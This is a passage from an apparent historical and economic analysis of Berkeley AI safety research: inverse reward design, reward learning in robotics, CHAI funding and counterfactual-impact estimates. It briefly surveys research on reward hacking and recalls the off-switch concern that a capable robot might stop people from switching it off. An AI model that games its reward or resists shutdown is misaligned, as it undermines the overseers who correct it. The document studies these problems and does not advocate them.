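Proxy rewards have since become a practical concern in large AI models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers now build them from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or automatic checkers. These proxies tend to fail on outputs unlike those they were built from, much as Alice's reward function failed on lava.

Several recent methods address this with different mathematics. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts, like IRD, with a human-written reward function. Its method has people compare the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy, then corrects only the parts of the function that gave too much reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a system learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong. *Robust Optimization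 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which cites IRD as earlier work, is the closest in spirit to Lavaland. It trains a system against a set of plausible reward functions, meaning those that correlate well enough with the true reward.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that any reward function fixed in advance can be safe for a sufficiently capable system. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes. Any particular good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer would have to identify very many acceptable alternatives, perhaps millions or billions. The proof relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about most others.

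If Marklund and colleagues are right, inference alone can't correct the flaws in a written reward function. An IRD robot that plans for the average of the reward functions it infers still maximises one fixed function, and it has no information about Alice's wishes beyond what she supplied. They suggest that the system should keep updating its objective and ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. The 2017 paper also proposed follow-up questions.

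### A question that engineers already had

The stated purpose of IRD is mostly reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe harms such as a robot destroyed in lava, a boat that circles to collect points, and a vacuum cleaner that releases dust so it can collect it again. They do not cite Bostrom or discuss a machine that resists control. They suggest a larger aim only by using terms from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and by hoping, at the end, to contribute to "the general study of the value alignment problem."

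Hadfield-Menell's reasons lean further towards safety. He told AXRP that the first two papers had argued for robots that are uncertain about their objectives, and that this one addressed which kind of uncertainty they should have. He also said that many of the failures people imagine in existential-risk scenarios come from features missing from the objective. So he came to the question through work with a clear safety motive, though he had also spent his early doctoral years adjusting objectives for robots. He described IRD as the place to start when applying the cooperative game outside human-robot interaction, yet a robotics paper used it within a year.

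The methods point to linguistics and machine learning, and the acknowledged funders again include both safety donors and public research agencies.

It is harder to judge than for the off-switch game whether someone else would have produced an equivalent result. Engineers had a practical reason to ask the question this time, since people who write reward functions for robots see them fail in new settings. Ratner's paper shows that roboticists could use the answer, but not that they would have found it themselves, because two of its three authors had worked on the original IRD paper. Independent discovery would be much better evidence, but none of the later methods provides it, since they all appeared after IRD was public.

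Ordinary concern for reliability would probably have produced an equivalent of inverse reward design within a few years, if any robot that becomes cautious where its reward function is untested counts as equivalent. A stricter standard would require the robot to treat the written reward function as an observation whose meaning depends on the training environment. The definition of reward design and the linguistic models were both available from about 2010, and nobody is known to have combined them before the Berkeley group did. This is some evidence that the safety motive mattered, but it is weaker than the evidence from the off-switch game, because a roboticist who had read the linguists' work would also have had a good reason to combine them.

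## Reward learning for cars and robot arms in Anca Dragan's laboratory

While she was co-authoring the three assistance papers, Dragan worked on self-driving cars and robot arms that estimate what people want. These robotics papers are a useful comparison because they involved some of the same people in the same years but had a different stated purpose. If Dragan and her colleagues were inferring reward functions for ordinary engineering reasons anyway, the safety motive looks less important to the Berkeley results. The comparison is much less useful if the robotics papers took their ideas from the safety work.

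### Cars that expect a reaction

Self-driving cars usually predict where other drivers will go and stay out of their way. Such a car may never merge into busy traffic, because it doesn't predict that anyone will make room. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a car that takes other drivers' reactions into account. For example, if the car edges into a lane, the driver behind will probably brake.

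Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, starts with a game in which the car and the driver have separate reward functions and neither knows the other's. The game is too hard to solve, and people don't usually follow game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks. She therefore assumed that the driver simply makes the best response to whatever the car does. The planner works in three steps:

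1. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a driver's reward function from examples of people driving.
2. The car considers a plan and calculates how a driver with that reward function would respond.
3. The car adjusts the plan to get a better result for itself, starts to carry it out, and soon plans again.

The resulting car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. In a user study, people drove the other car, and the results suggested that the planner could influence them in the intended ways.

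A car that keeps its distance, however, learns little about whether a nearby driver is aggressive or cautious. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the journal version, describes a car that tests other drivers, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether they give way. Testing drivers gave significantly better estimates of their style or attention than watching them passively.

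Like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the method involves two players, a hidden reward function and actions chosen for the information they bring. The crucial difference is that the car has its own objective. It estimates the driver's reward function to predict and influence her, rather than to give her what she wants.

Sadigh's stated goal was to use robots safely and reliably around people. She used "safety" to mean avoiding accidents and proving that a controller meets its specification. The journal paper cites Fern's work on assistants and Javdani's joystick work, but not CIRL or any literature on the risks of advanced AI. Dragan sat on Sadigh's thesis committee, but Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry supervised her, so the work didn't come from Dragan's laboratory alone.

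### Which of two drives is better

Learning a reward function from demonstrations requires people to demonstrate what they want, which is difficult with a robot arm that has many joints or with an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also find it hard to score a manoeuvre from 1 to 10. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people two possible drives and asked which they preferred.

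A simplified example with the noisily rational model shows how an answer changes the estimate. Suppose a passenger values a unit of speed at 1 and a unit of distance from other cars at $d$. The robot considers $d$ equally likely to be 0.25, 0.75 or 1.5. It shows her one drive that is a unit faster and another that stays two units further from other cars, and she picks the second.

| Value of $d$ | Advantage of the second drive, $2d-1$ | Probability that she picks it ($\beta = 1$) | Robot's new belief |
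|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 38% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 62% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 88% | 47% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If the robot had assumed that she never makes mistakes, it would have ruled out 0.25 entirely.

The robot learns little from asking her to compare two drives if one is both faster and further from other cars, because all three values of $d$ predict the same answer. A better second question would be a choice between one unit of speed and one unit of distance, because 0.75 and 1.5 predict different answers. Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm works with a continuous range of reward functions and constructs the pair of drives whose answer is expected to eliminate the most possibilities.

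They proved a bound on how many questions the algorithm needs. In a simulated driving task, it found the desired reward function faster than methods that picked questions passively or did not construct new drives. They also ran a user study, but the evidence that the algorithm is faster comes from the simulation.

Earlier work had come close to this method. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a 2020 paper by Hong Jun Jeon, Milli and Dragan, lists several precedents. In 2012, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State, with Aaron Wilson, published a Bayesian method that used comparisons of trajectories to learn a policy directly instead of a reward function. In 2016, Dragan and Srinivasa, with Rachel Holladay and Shervin Javdani, combined the noisily rational model with questions that the robot generates. So this idea had developed in robotics and machine learning independently of the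 Berkeley safety papers.

Safety researchers took up comparisons at the same time. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, used them to train neural networks as reward functions. Because comparisons were useful to both groups, a researcher's use of them doesn't show what motivated the work.

### A push on the arm

A person can also show a robot what she wants by pushing it. If a robot arm is carrying her mug too high above the table, she may push the arm down. A conventional controller gives way while she pushes, then returns to its original path, so she has to push again. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 paper by Bajcsy, O'Malley, Dragan and colleagues, treated the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

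The robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table. It updates the weights while it moves:

1. It plans the best path $\xi_R$ under its current weights $\hat\theta$.
2. When the person pushes, it bends this path smoothly in the direction of the push to estimate the path $\xi_H$ that she wants.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

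$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

4. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

Here $\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ sets how far each push moves the weights. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Its planned path has a total height of 30, and her push implies one with a total of 20. The new weight is $0.01 \times (20 - 30) = -0.1$, so height now counts against a path and the robot plans a lower one. If that path totals 24 and she again pushes toward 20, the weight falls to −0.14. When she stops pushing, the weights stay where they are.

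The rule follows from the noisily rational model after several approximations. Bajcsy and colleagues kept only the most probable set of weights, because tracking the probability of every possible set and planning with all of them takes too long while an arm is moving. They also approximated the model's normalising constant using the robot's current path. The log-probability of her push then depends on the weights only through the difference in reward between her path and the robot's. Maximising this log-probability, with a penalty for moving far from the initial weights, gives the rule. Like Fern's assistant, the robot never acts just to gather information.

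They tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup, and the participants had to get the arm to hold the cup upright, keep it close to the table or avoid passing over a laptop. Everyone tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a conventional controller.

With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time pushing than with the conventional controller, and the cup's movement was closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the conventional controller. They did not find the learning robot easier to predict. One participant thought that a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode".

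The conventional controller was easy to beat because it could not learn. Participants also had to reproduce a movement the researchers had shown them, so the study tested whether people can convey a goal they already know. The researchers also specified in advance that only two features could matter in each task, the robot's speed and one other. In a real kitchen, a person might push the robot to correct the mug's height, its angle or its distance from the stove.

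The paper's stated purpose is to help robots do everyday tasks with less effort from people. Its 22 references include Javdani's joystick work but no AI safety literature. They also omit CIRL, which Dragan had co-authored the year before. This omission is striking because the paper's formal model is close to an assistance game, with a true objective "known by the person but not known by the robot". Like Fern's and Javdani's models, however, the model does not include teaching.

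Robotics research alone could have led to this model. Bajcsy and colleagues said they were extending earlier work in which a robot infers which location a person wants to reach. They also noted that their update rule closely resembles rules from 2006 and 2015, which other researchers had derived differently. Those rules improved the robot's next attempt at a task, while the new rule corrected the attempt in progress. Somebody in robotics would probably have made that change fairly soon.

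### One formula for many kinds of evidence

By 2020, Dragan's group was treating the robotics and safety results as examples of one model. Jeon and colleagues proposed that whenever a person gives a robot feedback, she is choosing from a set of options, even if nobody lists them. The probability of her choice $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

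The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains her options. The function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path but cannot score a push or a sentence. The rest is the noisily rational model. To use a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to specify only the options and the translation:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that the choice represents |
|---|---|---|
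| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path she picks |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | The path she shows |
| Push | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Written reward function | Every reward function she could have written | What the robot does in training under hers |

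The last two rows come from the off-switch game and inverse reward design (IRD). The off-switch game ends after one decision, so its robot cannot use what it learns from being switched off. With the general formula, a robot can use that information in later decisions. Suppose a robot is about to carry soup across a rug. Finishing the trip is worth 2 if the owner doesn't mind and −2 if she does, while stopping is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, she switches the robot off with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the robot initially thought both cases equally likely, being switched off would make it 88% sure that she minds, and it could take another route next time.

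The formula also lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each depends only on the reward function. If a later comparison favoured the same conclusion just as strongly, the robot would be 98% sure. The robot can also calculate which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for refining its estimate.

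Even the type of feedback a person chooses can be informative. If a robot's owner switches it off when she could have nudged it, she probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

All these inferences depend on correctly identifying the options, which the robot usually cannot observe. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot with a wrong model of the person might learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Learning from users also takes control away from designers, which may be fine for a home robot but not for a self-driving car. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) adds the practical objection that its approach requires prior information about the tasks a person has in mind.

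The paper's stated purpose is broader than that of the car and arm papers. According to the impact statement, aligning AI systems with what people want becomes more important as the systems become more capable. The statement's examples are assistive robots, self-driving cars and recommender systems, and it does not mention catastrophe. Hadfield-Menell advised on the relationship between demonstrations and comparisons, and Christiano commented on the manuscript, so the robotics and safety researchers were clearly exchanging ideas by this point.

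### Dragan's route to safety

Russell influenced Dragan's career long before she worked with him. In a Future of Life Institute profile, she said she loved mathematics, went into computer science to apply it, and became interested in AI through the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. She then earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, where she developed legible motion.

By January 2017 Dragan was one of the lead researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and was speaking publicly about AI risk. In an interview after a conference on beneficial AI, published as *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she said the field had always assumed that somebody could tell an AI system exactly what to maximise. Robotics had already shown the danger of such assumptions, because researchers had defined how robots should move without considering people and had assumed that human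 demonstrations would be perfect. She expected the same kind of problem across AI.

She also raised the problem behind the off-switch game, that a sufficiently intelligent robot that had to obey every command to switch off might find a way to stop people from giving the command. But she thought that robots would not try to revolt, and described the immediate risk as unwanted, surprising behaviour from systems with badly specified goals.

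In the interview, Dragan said that an AI system should treat human input as "valuable observations about the true, underlying, desired objective". Later that year, Bajcsy and colleagues used similar language in the paper on pushing a robot arm, describing a push as providing "observations about the correct robot objective function". Dragan was using the same idea to explain value alignment and to make a robot carry a mug properly.

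Dragan explained the connection from the robotics side on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where she was introduced as a Berkeley professor who also consulted for the self-driving company Waymo. She repeated the argument behind inverse reward design (IRD) and suggested that the exchange between a robot and its designer could be a form of human-robot interaction, which would make IRD a natural subject for a roboticist.

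It is harder to tell whether robotics or the centre led her to work on safety. Her 2025 account of an intuition from her doctoral years favours robotics, but by the time she gave it she was already known for safety work. Her 2017 interview is closer to the events, but by then she had worked with Russell and joined CHAI, and the interviewer's organisation was concerned with AI risk. The most plausible explanation is that she learned from robotics how badly people specify objectives, and that working with Russell gave her a reason to consider the same problem in much more capable systems. The sources cannot show whether she would have made that connection without him. These early interviews also do not explain her later move to lead safety work at Google DeepMind.

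### An imperfect control group

The car work is the best evidence that reward inference at Berkeley did not depend on a safety motive. Sadigh presented the first paper in June 2016, two months before CHAI launched, and her supervisors did not co-write the safety papers. The work had an obvious engineering purpose, and IRL was already available. Berkeley researchers would probably have kept estimating people's reward functions even if Russell had not become concerned about advanced AI.

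That conclusion does not apply to everything they did with those estimates. A car that predicts a driver's behavior in order to merge ahead of her has no reason to defer to her, and the paper does not explain why a machine should accept correction. The arm paper comes closer to addressing this, since its robot serves the person and learns from her corrections. But it assumes that she can push the arm and does not consider whether the robot would have an incentive to prevent her.

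The arm paper is also a much weaker test of independence. It doesn't cite CIRL, but Dragan had already helped to write the CIRL paper, so the missing citation is little evidence of where the ideas came from. She was a lead researcher at CHAI, and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the arm paper. CHAI announced it as her work in *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (CHAI, 2017), although the announcement only reprinted the technical abstract and made no claim about AI risk.

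Dragan co-authored both the car work and CIRL in the same year. In her thesis, Sadigh thanked Jaime Fisac, first author of the 2017 paper on a robot that expects a person to teach it, for helpful conversations. There is no evidence that these contacts changed the car's design, but because of them the two projects cannot be treated as independent experiments.

Given the robotics papers, a safety motive therefore deserves less credit for reward inference in general, but almost as much as before for the off-switch result. The evidence on IRD is mixed. Dragan described it as part of human-robot interaction, which makes it more plausible that a roboticist would have arrived at it, but she did so only after helping to write the paper.

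## The 2016 grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The largest safety grant behind the Berkeley researchers' work came in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to UC Berkeley to launch CHAI under Russell. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, a list of Russell's other funding and a forecast of how the centre would do. University staff reviewed the text before publication and had a chance to correct it.

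### What the funder hoped to achieve

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to help build the field of AI safety. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build a career in it, and to let those already in the field spend more time on it. It also expected a well-funded group at a major university to help make AI safety a normal part of machine learning. The funder was still studying how philanthropists build new fields, but its impression was that successful efforts very often include new academic centres.

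It also wanted to support Russell himself. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation.

None of these reasons depends on a particular paper. The grant could have met its aims by drawing more people into the subject, even if every result from the centre's first two years would have appeared without the grant.

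The suggested research topics were closer to reward inference. The first was learning human values by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from several sources, such as text and video. The others were goals that depend on partly defined terms such as "health" and "death", the structure of human values, and conceptual questions about ideal value systems. The list did not include shutdown, the subject of the Berkeley result with the clearest safety motive, though the centre was free to study other topics.

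Open Philanthropy named seven co-investigators and collaborators besides Russell. Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Berkeley papers drew on Griffiths's earlier account of teaching and on an earlier definition of reward design by Singh Baveja, who publishes as Satinder Singh. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used Singh's definition in inverse reward design (IRD), they were borrowing from outside AI safety and also from a collaborator of their own centre.

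### Russell's other money

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year in later years. The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, which would cover 56% to 74% of the first year's budget and 16% of a later year's.

Stuart Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that he had committed most of this money or soon would, and that he did not plan to announce the centre without substantial new funding.

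That is the closest thing to a direct statement of what would have happened without the grant. It deserves some caution, because an applicant has an incentive to tell a funder that the project depends on the money. It also concerns the announcement of a centre rather than the research. Russell and his students had enough money to work on value alignment before the grant, and they had already posted the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) paper.

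Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder who would consider substantial support in the near future. Russell had applied for a National Science Foundation (NSF) Expedition grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. This would have provided $700,000 to $1 million a year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's grant. But the final deadline for proposals was January 2017, the decision would come at least a few months later, and competition was stiff, so Open Philanthropy chose not to wait. The NSF might have funded a similar centre about a year later, though the odds were probably poor.

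The funder also recorded a forecast, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered reasonably good. Unless the centre spent the grant unusually fast, it would need almost $900,000 a year from elsewhere to reach that level of spending, so the forecast depended partly on other donors. Because it covered only size and reputation, even a correct forecast would not show whether the same people would have done the same research without a centre.

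### Funding and leadership since 2016

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Daniel Dewey, who investigated that grant for the funder, had written the 2016 research priorities paper with Russell and Tegmark, so funder and recipient knew each other's thinking well.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, slightly more than twice the original grant, to expand the centre's research and student training. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, the funder updated the amount in April 2024. The three direct grants total about $17.7 million, and the last one runs until about 2026.

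More money reached the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that collaborates with it:

- Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 so that BERI could hire machine learning engineers to work with CHAI. Professors and students had convinced the funder that CHAI would make more progress with engineering help.
- A 2019 grant of $705,000 over two years paid for researchers hired by BERI and for other support to the centre, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, an online aggregator's copy of the funder's text.
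- After further support in February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing.

An outsider who counted only grants to the university would miss all of this.

Dragan's own laboratory later received safety funding too. Open Philanthropy gave it $775,000 in February 2025 under its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. The funder described the laboratory's aim as enabling "AI agents to work with, around, and in support of people". Dragan's conference biography uses nearly the same words but has "robots" instead of "AI agents", which suggests the laboratory could describe its work in much the same way to both AI safety and robotics researchers.

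The funder now calls itself Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). In March 2026, Russell was still listed first among CHAI's faculty, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its staff page. Mark Nitzberg was executive director and Sarah Otis was assistant director. Nitzberg is also interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Mark Nitzberg*.

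### Acknowledged funders

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. The table separates funders concerned with the risks of advanced AI from other funders.

| Paper | Safety funders | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| CIRL, June 2016 draft | No acknowledgments | No acknowledgments |
| CIRL, final version | CHAI, Future of Life Institute | DARPA, a Defense Sciences Office contract, Berkeley Deep Drive |
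| Off-switch game, 2017 version | CHAI and Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute | Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF |
| IRD | CHAI and Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute | Air Force Office of Scientific Research, NSF |
| Cars that affect other drivers, 2016 | Not established | Not established |
| Comparisons of two drives, 2017 | Not established | Probably NSF |
| Robot arm that learns from a push, 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Air Force Office of Scientific Research, NSF |

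The two DARPA entries for CIRL may refer to the same money, because the Defense Sciences Office is part of DARPA. The entry for the 2017 car paper is inferred from an archive record for Sadigh and colleagues that includes 1545126, which looks like an NSF award number.

The papers cannot be sorted into safety and robotics by their funders. Berkeley Deep Drive, a centre for research on self-driving cars, supported "The Off-Switch Game", and Open Philanthropy supported a paper on a robot arm that carries a cup. "Inverse Reward Design" and the robot arm paper share three funders, although only "Inverse Reward Design" draws on the AI safety literature.

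The off-switch and arm papers may even have drawn on the same public grant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked the NSF for a CAREER award, which goes to early-career faculty, and so did Bajcsy and colleagues. Dragan co-wrote both papers and was an assistant professor at the time, so the award was probably hers in both cases.

It is also unclear how Open Philanthropy's money reached the arm paper. The off-switch and IRD papers acknowledge both the centre and Open Philanthropy, but Bajcsy and colleagues thanked only Open Philanthropy. Perhaps the money came through the centre, which described Dragan as its co-investigator when it announced the paper, and they named only the original source. If so, part of a grant meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI went to research on how a robot arm can carry cups without spilling them. That may have been a sensible use, since the funder wanted safety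 research to become part of the wider field.

The overlap continued after these papers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) addresses how a robot should choose the comparisons it shows to a person, the problem Sadigh and Dragan had studied in 2017. This time Russell was a co-author, and Open Philanthropy and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

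### Two versions of the CIRL paper

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted the first version of the CIRL paper on 9 June 2016, about two months before the centre launched. The draft shows how much of the work they had finished by June. It has no acknowledgments, but that alone proves little because authors often add them only to the final version.

Nearly all the theory was already there, including the switching points in the paperclip example, as was the experiment with 500 reward functions.

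The changes after June were mostly to the experiment, which gained significance tests and a follow-up on how noisy the robot should assume the human to be. One conclusion also changed. The June version described the advantage of instructive demonstrations as especially large with ten features, but its figures supported this only for regret, and only just: teaching cut regret by 11.8 with ten features and by 11.1 with three. The robot's estimate of the weights improved much more with three features, and the final version states this. Programming a person to follow her half of the plan was described in June as something that "may not be feasible in reality", and later as clearly infeasible.

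The centre's money could have paid for work on these revisions, but not for the theory. The prospect of a grant might have influenced the authors earlier, since Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell several times and began concrete talks about a centre in 2016. But Hadfield-Menell dates his group's change of direction to 2014, so these talks probably do not explain it.

The dates don't, however, rule out another safety funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell describing his group's early work on safe AI as "funded previously by FLI", and gives CIRL as an example of the centre's kind of research. FLI is therefore more likely than Open Philanthropy to have funded CIRL. Russell also advised FLI as a member of its science advisory board.

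The off-switch and IRD papers came out after the centre launched, so it could have influenced both, although the dates don't show that it did.

### Three supervisors

Hadfield-Menell's three doctoral supervisors, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, all co-wrote each of the main papers. Russell led the centre, and Open Philanthropy had named the other two as co-investigators or collaborators. Without the grant, Hadfield-Menell would still have had the same supervisors, two of whom ran robotics research, and could have finished his doctorate. It is less clear whether he would have spent as much of it on value alignment. The new direction almost certainly came from Russell, but Abbeel and Dragan also contributed ideas and could have contributed money.

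Sadigh's case shows how loosely the centre's lists define membership. She wrote the car papers under Seshia and Sastry, yet CHAI's *People* lists her among its alumni, as a doctoral student from 2012 to 2017. The centre did not exist for most of those years, so the dates must describe her doctorate. The listing suggests some connection by the end of it, but doesn't show that the centre paid her or influenced her work on cars. Her papers would count as safety research if sorted by CHAI membership but as robotics if sorted by supervisor.

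### Fungibility

Even a complete list of funders would not show which funding led to which paper, because a grant for one project can free other money for a different one.

Suppose a professor has $100,000 of public money to spend as she likes and two students with $100,000 projects, one to study off switches and one to build robot arms. A donor then gives her $100,000 for the off-switch project, so she can fund both. If she would otherwise have spent the public money on off switches, the gift has in effect paid for the robot arm. If she would have spent it on the arm, the gift has paid for the off-switch research. In both cases the off-switch student truthfully thanks the donor and the robotics student truthfully thanks the public agency, so the acknowledgments are the same even though the gift had a different effect.

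Public money can free up safety funding in the same way. An NSF fellowship supported Hadfield-Menell while he wrote the off-switch paper, so his supervisors had less need to pay him from safety grants and could spend them on another student, a robot or a conference. A fellowship is especially fungible because it is tied to the student rather than the project. A defence contract for specified work is less fungible. BERI's money for engineers was probably somewhere in between, since CHAI might have hired some engineers anyway.

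Russell's budget suggests that at most roughly a quarter of the 2016 grant could have replaced money he already had. The Leverhulme Trust would pay about $750,000 over the grant's five years, and money from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA brought the total to at most $1.37 million. The other three quarters of the grant was additional funding, and the true share was probably higher because he had already committed most of the older money. Some of the money the grant could have freed was also meant for value alignment, so it would probably have gone to similar research.

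This limit covers only Russell's own funds. Abbeel, Dragan and the other collaborators had grants that Open Philanthropy did not list, and the centre's support may have let them spend those on robotics. If Open Philanthropy's grant also led the Future of Life Institute to give its next grant to a different university, part of the benefit went there. But a new centre may also attract donors who would not have funded a single professor, and the forecast of $2 million a year seems to have been based on that assumption.

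Payroll records would show much more clearly than the acknowledgments who paid each author and when. But we still wouldn't know how Russell, Abbeel and Dragan would have spent their other funding without the grant.

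## How the overlap changes estimates of counterfactual impact

People who ask what AI safety achieved at Berkeley may be asking any of three questions:

- What if Russell had not turned to safety in about 2014?
- What if nobody had funded the centre in 2016?
- What if no safety community had existed, so that nobody, Russell included, was working on AI in order to prevent a catastrophe?

Each counterfactual leaves out different people. If Russell had not changed direction, Hadfield-Menell would probably have stayed in robotics, but Soares's group and the Future of Life Institute would have carried on. If the centre had not existed, Russell and his students would still have worked on value alignment. If there had been no safety community, only roboticists, psychologists and theorists who had other reasons to work on the problem could have found the results.

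Without Russell, the off-switch result might have come a year or two late, because other safety researchers were already studying shutdown, but without the whole safety community it could have taken far longer. For the cooperative game (CIRL), removing the rest of the safety community along with Russell changes the estimate little, because the researchers closest to developing it independently were roboticists and psychologists outside that community. The centre made no difference to the game's theory, which was public two months before the centre launched. Either safety researchers or engineers could have discovered inverse reward design (IRD), since both were worried about badly written reward functions.

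### Value per year times years of delay

A simple model puts a number on each answer:

$$\text{value of the speed-up} = v \times \mathbb{E}[D]$$

Here $v$ is the value of having the result a year earlier, and $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is the expected delay in years without the factor that the counterfactual removes. If somebody else has a constant chance $h$ of publishing an equivalent result each year, the expected delay is $1/h$. An expected delay of three years therefore implies a one-in-three chance each year.

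That gives a rough check on the guess that a game in which the person teaches would have appeared within "a few years". Fern's group published its model of a hidden goal in 2007, and the teaching game appeared in 2016. If the chance had been one in three each year, the probability of nine years without the game would have been $(2/3)^9$, or less than 3%. With a chance of one in ten, it would have been 39%. The chance probably rose towards the end, because the account of teaching that Fisac and colleagues used came out in 2014 and Javdani and colleagues proposed the next step in 2015. Anything from three to ten years seems plausible.

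The delays and values in the table are illustrative guesses. A year's delay to CIRL is weighted twice as heavily as a year's delay to either other result because more later work builds on CIRL.

| Result | Value of a year | Delay if Russell had not turned to safety | Delay without the centre | Delay without a safety community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 2 | 3–10 | 0 | 3–10 |
| Off-switch game | 1 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 5–20 |
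| IRD | 1 | 1–5 | 0–1 | 2–6 |
| Total value of the speed-up | | 8–27 | 0–2 | 13–46 |

On these numbers, a donor who credited the 2016 grant with everything the safety community made possible would overstate its effect on the three papers by at least a factor of six. But the grant also paid for later work. Open Philanthropy expected long-term support to help Russell recruit, and results from the people he recruited would need separate rows.

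### What a label does to the total

An evaluator who ignores the delays and only classifies each paper gets very different totals. If the evaluator counts the first 20 years of each result's value, CIRL gets 40 units and each of the other papers gets 20.

| Method | CIRL | Off-switch game | IRD | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are safety work | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| CIRL and IRD are half safety work | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
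| Only the off-switch game is safety work | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All three are robotics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay without a safety community | 6–20 | 5–20 | 2–6 | 13–46 |

Reclassifying the papers from robotics to safety work raises the total from 0 to 80 without adding any information about what would have happened otherwise. Counting them all as robotics assumes that somebody else would have found the results at once, while counting them all as safety work assumes that nobody else would have found them for 20 years.

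Giving safety half the credit produces a total near the top of the range here, but only by luck, because the half is based on how the paper reads or who wrote it. Combining the two methods by halving CIRL's 6–20 to 3–10 would be a mistake. The estimated delay is already shorter because roboticists were close behind, so halving it would reduce the safety motive's credit twice for the same reason.

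### How often somebody else has the same idea

The sociologist Robert Merton studied discoveries that several scientists made independently. In a 1961 paper quoted by *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle of this kind, and that those made only once need a special explanation. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes the theory behind this view, which is that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

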